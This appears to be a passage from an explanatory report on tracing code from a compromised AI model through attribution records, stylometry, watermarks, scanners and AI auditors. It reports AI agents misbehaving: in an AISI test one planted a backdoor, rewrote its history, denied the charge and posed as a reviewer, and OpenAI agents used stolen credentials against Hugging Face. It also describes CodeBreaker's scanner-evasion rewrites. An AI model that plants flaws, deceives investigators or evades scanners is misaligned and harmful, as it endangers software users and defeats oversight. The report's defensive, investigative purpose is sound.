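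### The Linux kernel's short-lived tag

Many projects now have rules on disclosing AI use. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), contribution guidelines commonly recommend naming the tool and saying how much it helped. The picoclaw project requires contributors to label their contributions with one of three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. This label helps reviewers, but someone tracing code from a compromised model also needs to know the model version.

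The Linux kernel project briefly asked for an `Assisted-by` tag on patches made with AI. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that version 7.0 introduced the rule. Hellström (2026), in *[RFC PATCH] checkpatch* quotes a typical tag, `Assisted-by: GitHub Copilot:claude-sonnet-4.6`.

In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a change by the kernel developer Christian Brauner that shortened the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. On the kernel mailing list, Chehab (2026) quotes Theodore Ts'o's objection that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. Corbet also said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

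The shorter tag appeared in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, but it did not last either. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes an October proposal by Sasha Levin to drop the requirement. About 10% of the commits in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, but kernel developers believed actual AI use was much wider. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. If AI helped with 30% of all commits, the tag covered a third of the AI-assisted ones. If AI helped with 60%, the tag covered a sixth of them.

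The requirement was also hard to enforce. A developer argued on the mailing list that contributors can simply deny using AI, and that a rule nobody can enforce penalises honest people. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the maintainers decided to remove the requirement. The current kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a news report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. They now expect this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. The post objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused a serious defect. Investigators would face this problem if one of Mada's models, which altered only kernel code, had been widely used. They would have to search the mailing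 list's archive and match each email to the commits that followed.

### How records lose track of code

Code that a developer copies from a chat window usually leaves no marker. Git AI relies on agents to report their own edits, so it would count the pasted lines as the developer's. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. Its commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said AI had provided only autocompletion. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated, but the available evidence can't show who was right.

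Edit hooks, the small programs that report an agent's changes, can also miss code that the agent produces indirectly, such as a hundred files written by a script that the agent wrote. Cursor's specification says that tools should attribute those files to the agent. It suggests comparing the project before and after the script runs, but leaves the method to each tool.

`git blame` shows only the last change to each line, so later edits hide a model's work. If a colleague re-indents a function, `git blame` attributes every line in it to the colleague. In a study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code underwent further changes. Investigators therefore need to trace each line through all its earlier versions and treat it as suspect if the compromised model wrote any of them.

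Rewriting Git history can break the connection between a record and the code it describes. Suppose an agent makes three commits and a developer makes two, and the project squashes all five into one when it accepts the work. The new commit has a new hash, so an Agent Trace record that refers to one of the old commits no longer matches anything `git blame` returns, and the model's lines appear to have no record. A rebase, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project, causes the same problem.

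Content hashes help only if nobody has changed a single character of the block. Cursor lets the makers of each tool decide how to handle rebases and merges, though its specification supports Jujutsu, an alternative to git that gives each change an identifier which survives a rebase. Git AI's developers say their extension updates its logs after rebases and squashes. It can presumably do this only where it is installed, so a squash on a hosting service's website would need a separate arrangement.

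For these reasons, Horikawa and colleagues advise researchers to read a "human" label as meaning only that no recognised evidence of an agent was found. An investigator can use the provider's customer list to rule out unmarked code from teams that had no access to the compromised model. This may wrongly exclude some code, because developers may use personal accounts and a gateway may choose a different model from the one they requested.

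### Records that an agent can rewrite

A compromised coding agent may also falsify the records. In July 2026, an agent did this during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, which ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Instead, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test.

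The agent submitted the code in a pull request with a working bug fix. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a bystander then warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and replaced the history of its branch (its separate line of commits) with a version that hid the evidence. It also used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer rejected the pull request, and AISI found no resulting harm.

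Nobody had tampered with Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and the agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that its targets were real. The incident shows that an agent can alter several kinds of evidence at once. Someone who later saw only the rewritten branch and the second account's comment would have found a bug fix with a favourable review. AISI discovered the attempt through its own security monitoring and reconstructed it from transcripts of the runs.

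Investigators should therefore ask who could have changed each record. A trailer is ordinary text, so the agent can omit it or name another model in it. An attacker could also add a false trailer to cast suspicion on a model that wasn't compromised. A record that the harness makes automatically is better evidence than one that the model writes, but Git AI keeps its checkpoints in a folder inside the repository, where an agent with the developer's permissions could edit them. Its git notes can also be changed without changing the commit's hash.

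The agent normally cannot access logs on a hosting service, a company gateway or the provider's servers. Investigators can compare these logs with the repository to find commits with missing markers. If the gateway logged 40 requests from a developer's agent in the hour before a large commit, and the commit has no trailer, investigators have good reason to treat it as AI-written.

### Recording code as the model writes it

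Horikawa and colleagues recommend that makers of coding agents record attribution at commit time, because later detection cannot recover a signature that someone has removed. When they tried to recognise unsigned agent commits from their content, at most a third of the commits their detectors flagged came from agents.

Recording each edit when the model makes it is better still, because the tool can then log which lines are new, which model it requested and what the prompt was. By the time of the commit, the developer may have changed many of the lines, and the agent may have switched models. Git AI's checkpoints record edits this way, although a reliable version would also send a copy of each record to a server that the agent can't alter.

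Cursor's example record takes up less than two kilobytes, so a million such records would fit in two gigabytes. Full transcripts are much larger and can contain passwords, customer data and unreleased plans. Git AI's version for teams removes secrets and personal information from transcripts, which protects people but could also delete evidence of what an agent leaked.

Developers may want to switch recording off because Git AI's records link named people to the amount of AI-written code they accept, and its commercial version gives managers dashboards for comparing how teams use agents. A smaller record, with only the time, the model version, the commit and a hash of the new lines, could avoid part of this problem. It would be enough for most of the query above without storing any prompt or the developer's name.

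Better records can also create false confidence. Suppose a company records every edit by its official coding agent, and these edits make up 60% of its new code. The company may assume that people wrote the other 40%, although some of it came from chat windows and unapproved tools. If the compromised model was behind one of those tools, a search of the records would find nothing. Agent Trace has a contributor type, `unknown`, for code whose origin nobody can determine, and the company should use it for any of that 40% whose author it can't confirm.

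## Can code be traced to a model when there are no records?

Unmarked code can still contain traces of the model that wrote it. Every model has habits, such as how it names variables, and a provider can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its model's output. Investigators may need such traces to answer any of three questions, from easiest to hardest:

- Did a person or an AI write this code?
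- Which model wrote it?
- Did the tampered model write it, or the clean version of the same model?

The exposure window is sometimes enough to separate a model's clean code from its suspect code, because anything the model wrote before the tampering is clean. It isn't enough if someone published a tampered copy of an open-weight model while the clean original stayed in use. Both versions then wrote code in the same months, so unless investigators can tell their output apart, they have to treat everything either version wrote as suspect.

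### How a classifier learns a model's style

Stylometry means identifying authors by measurable habits. Researchers first applied it to code by people, and one system picked the right author from 8,903 programmers 92.3% of the time. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, list the features that such systems use, including these:

| Feature | What the system measures |
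|---|---|
| Names | Average length, and the share written like `user_count` rather than `userCount` |
| Layout | Tabs or spaces, and where the braces go |
| Comments | How many there are, and whether they have their own lines |
| Token sequences | How often each run of one to five tokens appears |
| Syntax | How often each type of node appears in the abstract syntax tree |
| Complexity | How deeply loops and conditions are nested, and how many paths run through the code |

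Building a classifier from these features takes four steps.

1. Give every candidate model the same programming tasks, and label each program with the model that wrote it.
2. Turn each program into a list of numbers, one for each feature.
3. Train the classifier on most of the programs. A common choice, XGBoost, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
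4. Test it on the remaining programs. For each one, the classifier gives every candidate a probability, and the highest is its answer.

A language model can replace step 2 by learning the useful features itself. Bisztray and colleagues took CodeT5+, an open code model, removed the half that generates text, and added a small network that turns the model's internal representation of a program into a probability for each candidate.

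The differences can be visible even in a trivial program. When asked for a C program that prints one sentence, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote the same code, but GPT-4o added two comments.

### High accuracy among known models

Bisztray and colleagues built LLM-AuthorBench, a test set of 32,000 C programs written by eight models. Their modified CodeT5+ distinguished GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's with 97.56% accuracy, and identified which of five models from different companies wrote a program with 95.40% accuracy. XGBoost reached 90.8% on the five-model task after less than a minute of training, while CodeT5+ took about three hours to train.

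These figures may be too high. The programming tasks come from only 300 templates, such as sorting a given number of integers with bubble sort, so each model wrote about 13 programs per template. Bisztray and colleagues set aside 20% of the programs for testing but don't mention keeping the templates used in testing out of the training data. The classifier probably trained on near-copies of many of the test programs.

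*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 50,000 programs by 20 models. It reports 95.8% accuracy among five GPT models, 94.6% among ten models and 88.5% among all twenty. The detailed results, which probably come from a faster and less precise training method, are slightly lower for ten models (93.6%) and twenty (86.0%). This dataset also repeats its tasks, but when the researchers tested one of their five-model classifiers on 500 programs for new tasks, its accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points.

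Replacing all the names in the JavaScript with short, meaningless ones also did little to hide which model wrote it. After a tool made this change, accuracy among twenty models fell by only about two points. One reason may be that models differ in how data moves through their programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity in data flow was 0.40 between programs by the same model and 0.19 between programs by different models.

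*Code Fingerprints* describes a method that tries to separate a model's style from the task. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models solve the same programming puzzles in four languages. For each program, a neural network produces a list of numbers, and a second network estimates the part that comes from the task. Subtraction leaves the style:

*style = whole program − task content*

Training has two goals. The estimates of task content should agree whenever different models solve the same puzzle, and the remaining style should identify the model. The training minimises

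*total loss = classification error + 0.2 × disagreement about task content*

On 228 puzzles kept out of training, the method was 92.72% accurate for code without comments and 98.38% for code with them. Because the test puzzles were new to the classifier, this is better evidence than the LLM-AuthorBench result. However, the subtraction itself contributed little. For Java code without comments, accuracy was 93.17% with subtraction and 92.65% without it.

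Easy puzzles were often harder to attribute than difficult ones, probably because every model writes much the same short, standard solution. Many small functions in ordinary software are like this too.

### What happens outside the laboratory

In each of these experiments, every model got the same tasks and the classifier got a list of models to choose from. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) set harder conditions, with two million code samples in nine languages from 77 models and human programmers.

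One study trained detectors to distinguish human code from AI code using puzzle solutions in three languages, then tested them on other languages, research code and general-purpose software. Every trained detector scored below random guessing, which had an F1 score of 0.46 averaged over the two classes. Several scored exactly 0.18, the score for giving every file the less common label. Most errors were human-written files labelled as AI-written. Some human-written files were misclassified by every detector, but no AI-written file was. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for the task, reached 0.62 on a sample of the files when told to reason step by step, and newer models may do better.

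Identifying the family of models behind a program was harder still. The best detector's F1 score was 0.33. It recognised 81% of the programs written by OpenAI's models but only 7% of those by DeepSeek's, and it labelled nearly half the programs by StarCoder, a family trained mainly on public code, as human. Orel and colleagues trained standard detectors without trying to maximise their scores, so a specialist could probably do better. But the gap between 0.33 and the 95% on LLM-AuthorBench is too large for tuning alone to explain.

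The table shows how much each kind of change matters. The rows use different tests, so only the two results within each row can be compared.

| What changed | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of software | Human or AI (Orel and colleagues) | F1 0.63 | F1 0.20 |
| New programming languages | Human or AI (Orel and colleagues) | F1 0.63 | F1 0.42 |
| No Python in training, no comments | Four models (Guo and colleagues) | 85.3% | 69.7% |
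| New models from known families | Model family (Orel and colleagues) | F1 0.15 | F1 0.05 |
| Comments removed | Five models (Bisztray and colleagues) | 92.7% | 85.5% |
| Names shortened | Twenty models (Tihanyi and colleagues) | 86.0% | 83.6% |

New models are a particular problem for investigators because a classifier can only attribute code to candidates in its training data. A classifier trained on code from five models will attribute code by a sixth, or by a person, to one of those five. Investigators therefore need code samples from every model that the developers might have used.

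Short snippets also contain too little evidence. AICD Bench excludes files of fewer than six lines, but an agent's bug fix may change only one line. The best measurement of the effect of length comes from prose. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had an AI reword answers by eight models, then removed the formatting and punctuation. A classifier identified the right model about half the time from a whole answer, but only 22% to 27% of the time from 50 words. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

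Modarres and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how much freedom the task left the model. Before any rewording, their classifier was right about 85% of the time when the models explained something, but only 36% of the time when they rewrote a given text. An agent editing an existing file has similarly little freedom, since it usually follows the file's conventions.

None of these studies measured what happens when people edit AI-written code. AICD Bench includes a related category, human code that an AI rewrote or completed. The best detector recognised 39% of it and labelled 58% as entirely AI-written. Deliberate disguise could reduce accuracy more. In earlier research that Bisztray and colleagues cite, small edits designed to mislead two classifiers that identify human programmers by their code succeeded in 99% of attempts.

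### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if the suspect model wrote only a small part of the code. Suppose a company has 100,000 functions without records, and the suspect model wrote 1,000 of them. A classifier about as good as the best result on LLM-AuthorBench might find 97% of those and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. It would then flag 970 functions correctly and 2,970 wrongly.

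It correctly flags 970 functions and misses 30. It also flags 3% of the other 99,000, or 2,970. Of the 3,940 flagged functions, only about a quarter came from the suspect model. In general,

*share of flags that are correct = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]*

where *p* is the share of the code that the suspect model wrote, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. LLM-AuthorBench hides this effect because it contains equal numbers of programs by each model.

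| Case | Functions flagged | Correct flags | Share correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% detected, 3% false positives | 3,940 | 970 | 25% | 30 |
| The same classifier, after other evidence rules out 90,000 functions | 1,240 | 970 | 78% | 30 |
| The same detection rate, but 0.1% false positives | 1,069 | 970 | 91% | 30 |
| 70% detected, 30% false positives | 30,400 | 700 | 2% | 300 |

The second row shows why investigators should use other evidence first. A provider's customer list or the commit dates might show that 90,000 of the functions could not have come from the suspect model. Excluding them makes most of the classifier's flags correct, even though the classifier itself is no better. The last row is closer to what might happen with unfamiliar software. When Horikawa and colleagues ran their detectors on unsigned commits in real projects, most of the flags were also wrong.

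A list that is 25% correct is still useful for deciding what to read first, because a flagged function is about 25 times as likely to be suspect as one picked at random. But being on the list is poor evidence against any particular function. Being off the list doesn't clear a function either, because the 96,060 unflagged functions include the 30 that the classifier missed.

### Telling a tampered model from the clean one

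No published study appears to have tested whether a classifier can distinguish a tampered model's code from code by the clean original. The closest evidence is again about prose. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on mathematics problems using LoRA, the method behind Mada's backdoor, then varied the strength of the change from 5% to 100%. A classifier could distinguish the altered model from the original more easily as the change got stronger, but it could barely distinguish Llama versions at adjacent strengths. Even for separately released Llama models, accuracy was only 61% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%.

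A backdoor should be harder to detect than mathematics training because the attacker wants the model to seem unchanged. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) formally defines this aim as keeping the tampered model's average error about the same as a clean model's when the trigger is absent.

Two models can make equally few errors and still differ in style, so a backdoor could leave traces in harmless code. Model equality testing can use such differences to detect fine-tuning in a live model, but it compares several answers to each known prompt. Investigators studying old code in a repository have only one answer to each prompt, and they usually no longer have the prompt.

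Investigators could improve accuracy by judging many functions together. Suppose a classifier is right only 55% of the time on a single function, and investigators know that one version of the model wrote all 401 functions in a project. If the errors are independent, a majority vote identifies the right version about 98% of the time. The errors would probably not be independent, since functions in the same project resemble one another, but whole projects are still a more promising target than single functions. Investigators would also need both versions of the model to train such a classifier.

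### How a watermark works

A watermark does not depend on patterns that occur naturally in a model's output. In the most common kind, the system that runs the model changes how the model chooses tokens.

1. Before each token, a secret key and the previous token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red.
2. The system slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more than half the time.
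3. Anyone with the key can later recompute the splits and count the green tokens.

In text without the watermark, about half the tokens are green by chance. The detector measures the excess:

*z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)*

where *G* is the number of green tokens and *n* is the total. If 160 of 200 tokens in a piece of prose are green, *z* is 8.5, which would practically never happen by chance.

Code leaves less room for this because syntax and convention decide many tokens. After `import numpy as`, nearly every programmer writes `np`, and forcing a different choice could break the program. Suppose 150 of the 200 tokens in a function are fixed and half of them happen to be green. If the model picks green tokens for 40 of the other 50, the total is 115 and *z* is only 2.1. About 2% of unmarked functions would score at least that high, so searching 99,000 of them would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

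SWEET, a watermark for code, avoids much of this problem by marking and counting only the tokens the model was uncertain about. With 40 green tokens out of 50, *z* rises to 4.2, and only about one unmarked function in 84,000 would score as high. Short functions are still hard to identify. If only ten tokens are counted and eight are green, *z* is 1.9.

A model has more freedom in writing comments than in writing code, but anyone can delete comments without affecting the program. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *CODE ACROSTIC* that deleting comments greatly weakens existing watermarks. Their method uses a list of cue words to find the parts of the code where the model has more choice, and puts the watermark there.

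### Reformatting and rewriting

Ordinary tools can erase a watermark by accident. *MATRIX* (2026) reports tests with Black, a program that puts Python code into a standard layout. SWEET failed because its detector needs the original sequence of tokens to recompute the splits, and the new layout changed that sequence. Another watermark, ACW, did poorly because it partly relies on the formatting that Black replaces. The detector for MATRIX's own watermark still recognised 97% to 100% of the marked code. Many projects run a formatter on every commit, so a watermark that formatting erases is of little use to investigators.

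Rewriting by another model weakens watermarks more. In tests in *SWaRL* (2026), two small models refactored watermarked code, restructuring it without changing what it does. The AUC fell by 14% to 17% for a standard token watermark, by more than 11% for SWEET, and by 2% to 9% for SWaRL's own watermark.

A stronger model can replace almost every coding choice that carried the watermark. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark that survived in 32.8% of files after GPT-3.5 refactored them, and attributes even this to incomplete refactoring. According to the paper, the same limit applies to every watermark added to the syntax of finished code. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to raise that limit by training a watermark against a rewriting model over several rounds. They report that it becomes more robust, even against kinds of rewriting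 not used in training.

Refactoring preserves behaviour, so if a developer asks a clean model to tidy a function that the compromised model wrote, the watermark may disappear while the vulnerability remains.

### Who controls the watermark

An attacker who controls the tampered model may also control its watermark. The serving system usually applies the watermark, so an intruder there could switch it off whenever the trigger appears, leaving only the harmful code unmarked. Someone who stole the watermark key could also watermark code written by other models, so that investigators trace it to the wrong model. Users of an open-weight model run the software that chooses the tokens, so they can leave the watermark out.

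If an intruder swaps the weights but leaves the rest of the serving system alone, the watermark stays intact, but the clean and tampered models produce the same mark. A provider could change the watermark key every week to show roughly when the model wrote each function. The detector would then have to try every key, and each extra key raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Watermarks in training data

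A dataset watermark helps the owner of a collection of code prove that someone trained a model on it, but it does not mark everything the model writes. The owner plants a harmless backdoor in the data by pairing unusual coding habits. In one scheme, programs that create a list with `list()` instead of `[]` also write `range(0, n)` instead of `range(n)`. A model trained on these programs learns the connection, so the owner can give a suspect model code that contains `list()` and check whether it writes `range(0, n)` more often than expected.

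Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeCoMa*, developed a way to find and remove such pairs.

1. Replace names, numbers and strings in the code with placeholders, so that different versions of the same habit look alike. Keep a separate list of the words used in names and comments.
2. Count how often each pair of elements occurs in the same sample.
3. Select pairs that occur unusually often, with a count more than three standard deviations above the average for both elements.
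4. Discard pairs that are also common in clean code, such as `numpy` and `np`, and remove every sample that contains one of the remaining pairs.

In tests, DeCoMa found every marked sample for all 14 types of watermark. Two of the 14 were poisoning attacks that the researchers used as watermarks, which suggests that investigators could also use DeCoMa to search training data for a backdoor. Unlike CodeTracer, which starts from a known bad completion, DeCoMa needs only the data and some clean code for comparison. It searched 450,000 samples in about 17 minutes.

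DeCoMa also wrongly flagged about 37% of the clean samples. This hardly matters to someone who wants to steal a dataset, because a model trained on the remaining samples performed almost as well. But an investigator with 80,000 files would have to check roughly 30,000 clean ones. DeCoMa could also miss a small attack, because it compares each pair only with pairs that occur in at least 0.04% of the samples. The 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones in the CodeTracer tests make up only 0.025%.

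## How can the harmful lines be found in suspect code?

Once investigators know which code the compromised model may have written, they have to find the attacker's flaws among many more ordinary mistakes. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time even when the prompt named no client. If a model with that error rate wrote 1,000 functions and 20 of them contained planted flaws, a perfect reviewer would find about 206 flawed functions, and only about a tenth of those would be the attacker's.

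A planted flaw can look exactly like an accidental one. The company has to fix both kinds, but a planted flaw is more likely to have copies elsewhere, so recognising one as planted speeds up the rest of the search.

One of the patches that Mada prints is for a function in a Linux kernel USB driver. The original function increases a shared counter without a lock, so two processes can change it at once and corrupt the value. The compromised model's patch correctly takes the lock first and releases it at the end, but it also adds a line that prints "Hacked" to the system log. If the model had instead added no such line and taken the lock just after increasing the counter, the patch would have looked like a proper fix but left the bug in place.

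### Searching for a known pattern

An investigator who has one copy of the harmful code can look for others. A text search can find Mada's line, but it can't find the late lock, because that patch contains the same statements as the correct patch in a different order.

CodeQL, the scanner that Microsoft used to check the code of backdoored models, can search for the order of operations as well as for words. It stores a program in a database, where investigators can search, for example, for every function that changes a shared counter before taking the lock. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid an implant called Solorigate in updates to widely used network software, Microsoft used CodeQL to search its own source code for names, fixed values and behaviour that resembled the implant (Microsoft, 2021). According to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Microsoft releases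 open-source CodeQL queries to assess Solorigate compromise*, the queries were quick to write, were more accurate than text searches and left far less to check by hand.

Harmless code can resemble an implant by coincidence, so Microsoft's staff still had to review every match. The attackers could also have written different code elsewhere, which the CodeQL queries might miss. GitHub (2021) called the queries a heuristic and advised anyone who got a match to compare the code CodeQL had analyzed with the original source. The SolarWinds attackers had inserted their implant during the build, when a computer turns source code into a finished program, so the stored source looked clean.

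How often a pattern appears can help distinguish planted flaws from common mistakes. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 432,243 public Python files for the unsafe way of rendering web templates that CodeScan and CodeTracer also looked for. Ten files used it, compared with 536 that used the safe function. At that rate, about two in every 100 files that render templates would be unsafe, so carelessness would be a poor explanation if 30 in 100 were unsafe in the suspect code.

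### Static analysis and its disguises

A static analyser examines code without running it and applies general rules about what makes code unsafe, so it needs no example of the attacker's work. However, an attacker can test a flaw against the same rules in advance.

Yan, Wang and colleagues automated this in an attack called CodeBreaker.

1. Give GPT-4 a piece of vulnerable code and the rule that detects it, and ask for a version that does the same thing without breaking the rule.
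2. Run three scanners on the new version and calculate its score.
3. Save the versions that get past all three scanners, and send the best of the others back to step 1.
4. Test the saved versions on two more scanners that played no part in the rewriting.

The score rewards evasion but penalises large changes, which a person might notice:

*score = (1 − distance from the original syntax tree) × number of scanners evaded*

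The table gives the share of GPT-4's rewritten versions that each scanner missed.

| Scanner | Unsafe web template | Certificate check disabled | Server open to all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 85.5% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| Snyk Code | 85.5% | 88.8% | 100% |
| Bandit | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| SonarCloud | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| CodeQL | 61.8% | 79.4% | 100% |

Some of the 100% figures may be weak evidence that the disguise worked. Bandit and SonarCloud also missed every unsafe template that the researchers rewrote with simpler, mechanical methods, so the two tools may have had no rule for that flaw.

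A very small change can disguise harmful code. Python programs switch off certificate checks with `verify=False`. Changing this to `verify=int(False)` has the same effect, and two versions that contained this change got past all five scanners. Getting past GPT-4 as a reviewer took more effort. CodeBreaker encoded the name of the template library, and to fool the ChatGPT website it assembled the name from character codes. Such code looks odd to a person, and investigators can search for it directly because an ordinary web page has little reason to hide a library's name.

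GPT-4 is long outdated, and current models probably detect many of these tricks, but attackers can use current models too. In the 2026 CodeTracer tests, Gao and colleagues found that CodeQL still failed to detect disguised payloads.

Static analysis would probably pass Mada's patch, since kernel code often prints to the log and no security rule forbids it. A scanner might catch the late lock, though, if it can identify which lock protects the counter.

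### Running the code

Mada's models fixed every bug, so tests for those bugs would pass. Few tests also check the log for unexpected entries. The code with the late lock would pass most tests too, because the counter goes wrong only when two processes reach it at almost the same moment.

Fuzzing runs a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs, usually to look for crashes. This works well for accidental bugs, but a competent attacker's backdoor doesn't make the program crash. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for inconsistent behaviour instead.

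One example is `sudo`, a Unix command that lets one user run programs as another. An attacker adds a line that accepts the password `let_me_in` from anyone. `sudo` prints an error message for any other wrong password, but for this one it starts the requested program. ROSA detects the difference in three steps.

1. Fuzz the program briefly and save inputs that represent the different ways it can behave.
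2. Fuzz it for much longer. Match each new input with a saved one that the program should treat in the same way.
3. Compare the system calls, the requests that the program makes to the operating system. If they differ, report the pair of inputs to a person.

The detection tool ROSA found all 17 backdoors in a test set, 7 of them from real incidents, in an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven suspicious behaviours per program. Stringer, a static analysis tool built for the same job, was faster but found only four of the 17 and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

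ROSA can only find a flaw that makes a program respond differently to some inputs than to similar ones. Mada's line runs on every call to the function, so no input stands out. The unsafe web template likewise handles every visitor's text in the same unsafe way. An attacker could also store only a cryptographic hash of the secret password, which would leave the fuzzer nothing to guess the password from.

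A simpler comparison works better for Mada's patch. Investigators can run the function with and without the patch on the same inputs and compare the logs, and the extra message would appear immediately. To find the late lock, they would need a tool that detects two processes using the same memory without protection, and a test that makes the processes run at the same time.

### Writing the change again with a trusted model

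Investigators can also ask a model they trust to make the same change and look at where the two versions differ.

1. Restore the project to its state just before the suspect change. Take the original request from the session log, or reconstruct it from the bug report and commit message.
2. Have the trusted model make the change several times.
3. Remove differences in layout and variable names.
4. List everything in the suspect version that no new version contains, and everything in all the new versions that the suspect version lacks.
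5. Have a person examine the items on the list.

This would expose both kernel patches. The unaltered originals of Mada's models never added the extra line, so it would be the main difference left after step 3. The late lock would also show up, because the new versions would take the lock first.

The number of repetitions matters because honest programmers and models make different choices. Suppose the suspect code contains a harmless choice that the trusted model makes 20% of the time. The probability that none of ten new versions contains it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and each time this happens someone has to check a false alarm. With 30 versions, the probability falls to about 0.1%. The method suits short fixes best because a large feature contains hundreds of such choices, and the trusted model may never make some of them.

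Comparison with a trusted model also misses any flaw that both models produce, such as when both omit the same check. Few published studies test this method on planted flaws, so its error rates are largely unknown.

### Asking another model to review the code

A model can read far more code than a person can, and it can look for flaws that nobody has written a rule for. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a benchmark in which models audit research codebases, half of them sabotaged, estimate the probability of sabotage and propose repairs. Intelligibberish's *When AI Sabotages Science, We Catch It Less Than Half the Time* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.77 and a 42% success rate at proposing the right repair. A model can suspect a codebase without finding the faulty line, so the 42% is not the share of sabotage caught, although the title presents it that way. Bugs in the honest versions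 also caused false alarms, and an investigator of AI-written code would constantly face the same problem.

There are better figures for models that read the logs of other AI agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, had people label logs in which agents misbehaved. According to its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the other logs. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on how its work is scored, but only about 80% of the sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs badly.

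A planted flaw is visible in the code, like reward hacking, but can pass for poor work, like sandbagging. METR's monitors detected sandbagging well only when they had access to the agent's reasoning, so surviving session logs could help find planted flaws. The test set contained few natural examples, so it is uncertain how well the figures apply to a real attack.

If 20 of 1,000 suspect patches were harmful, a reviewing model that performed as well on code as the best auditors did on sandbagging would flag 16 of them, along with 49 clean patches. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case, because the false alarms multiply, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

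The estimate corrects the share of flagged items for the model's known errors:

*share harmful = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)*

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. With 65 of 1,000 patches flagged, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. But the number of flags varies by chance, and the 95% range for the estimate runs from about 0% to 4%. Auditing can therefore show whether a problem is common, but it is much less precise about the rare flaws that a narrow trigger produces.

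### A review that cost $400,000

The best account of a large AI-assisted review is of a case where agents misbehaved without any known tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

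The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 in API credits. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered work on the messages. According to Hall and Thompson, OpenAI had to raise the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million.

METR says these agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand but expect that other errors remain. Even so, the investigators could not have covered the material in the time available without AI.

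One error is particularly relevant to code review. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a commit message that made it look harmless. The agent that reviewed the transcript did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

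Anthropic found a similar weakness when it audited models it had deliberately trained to commit sabotage. Its automated auditor identified only one of the three. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for concerning behaviour.

### When the reviewer shares the problem

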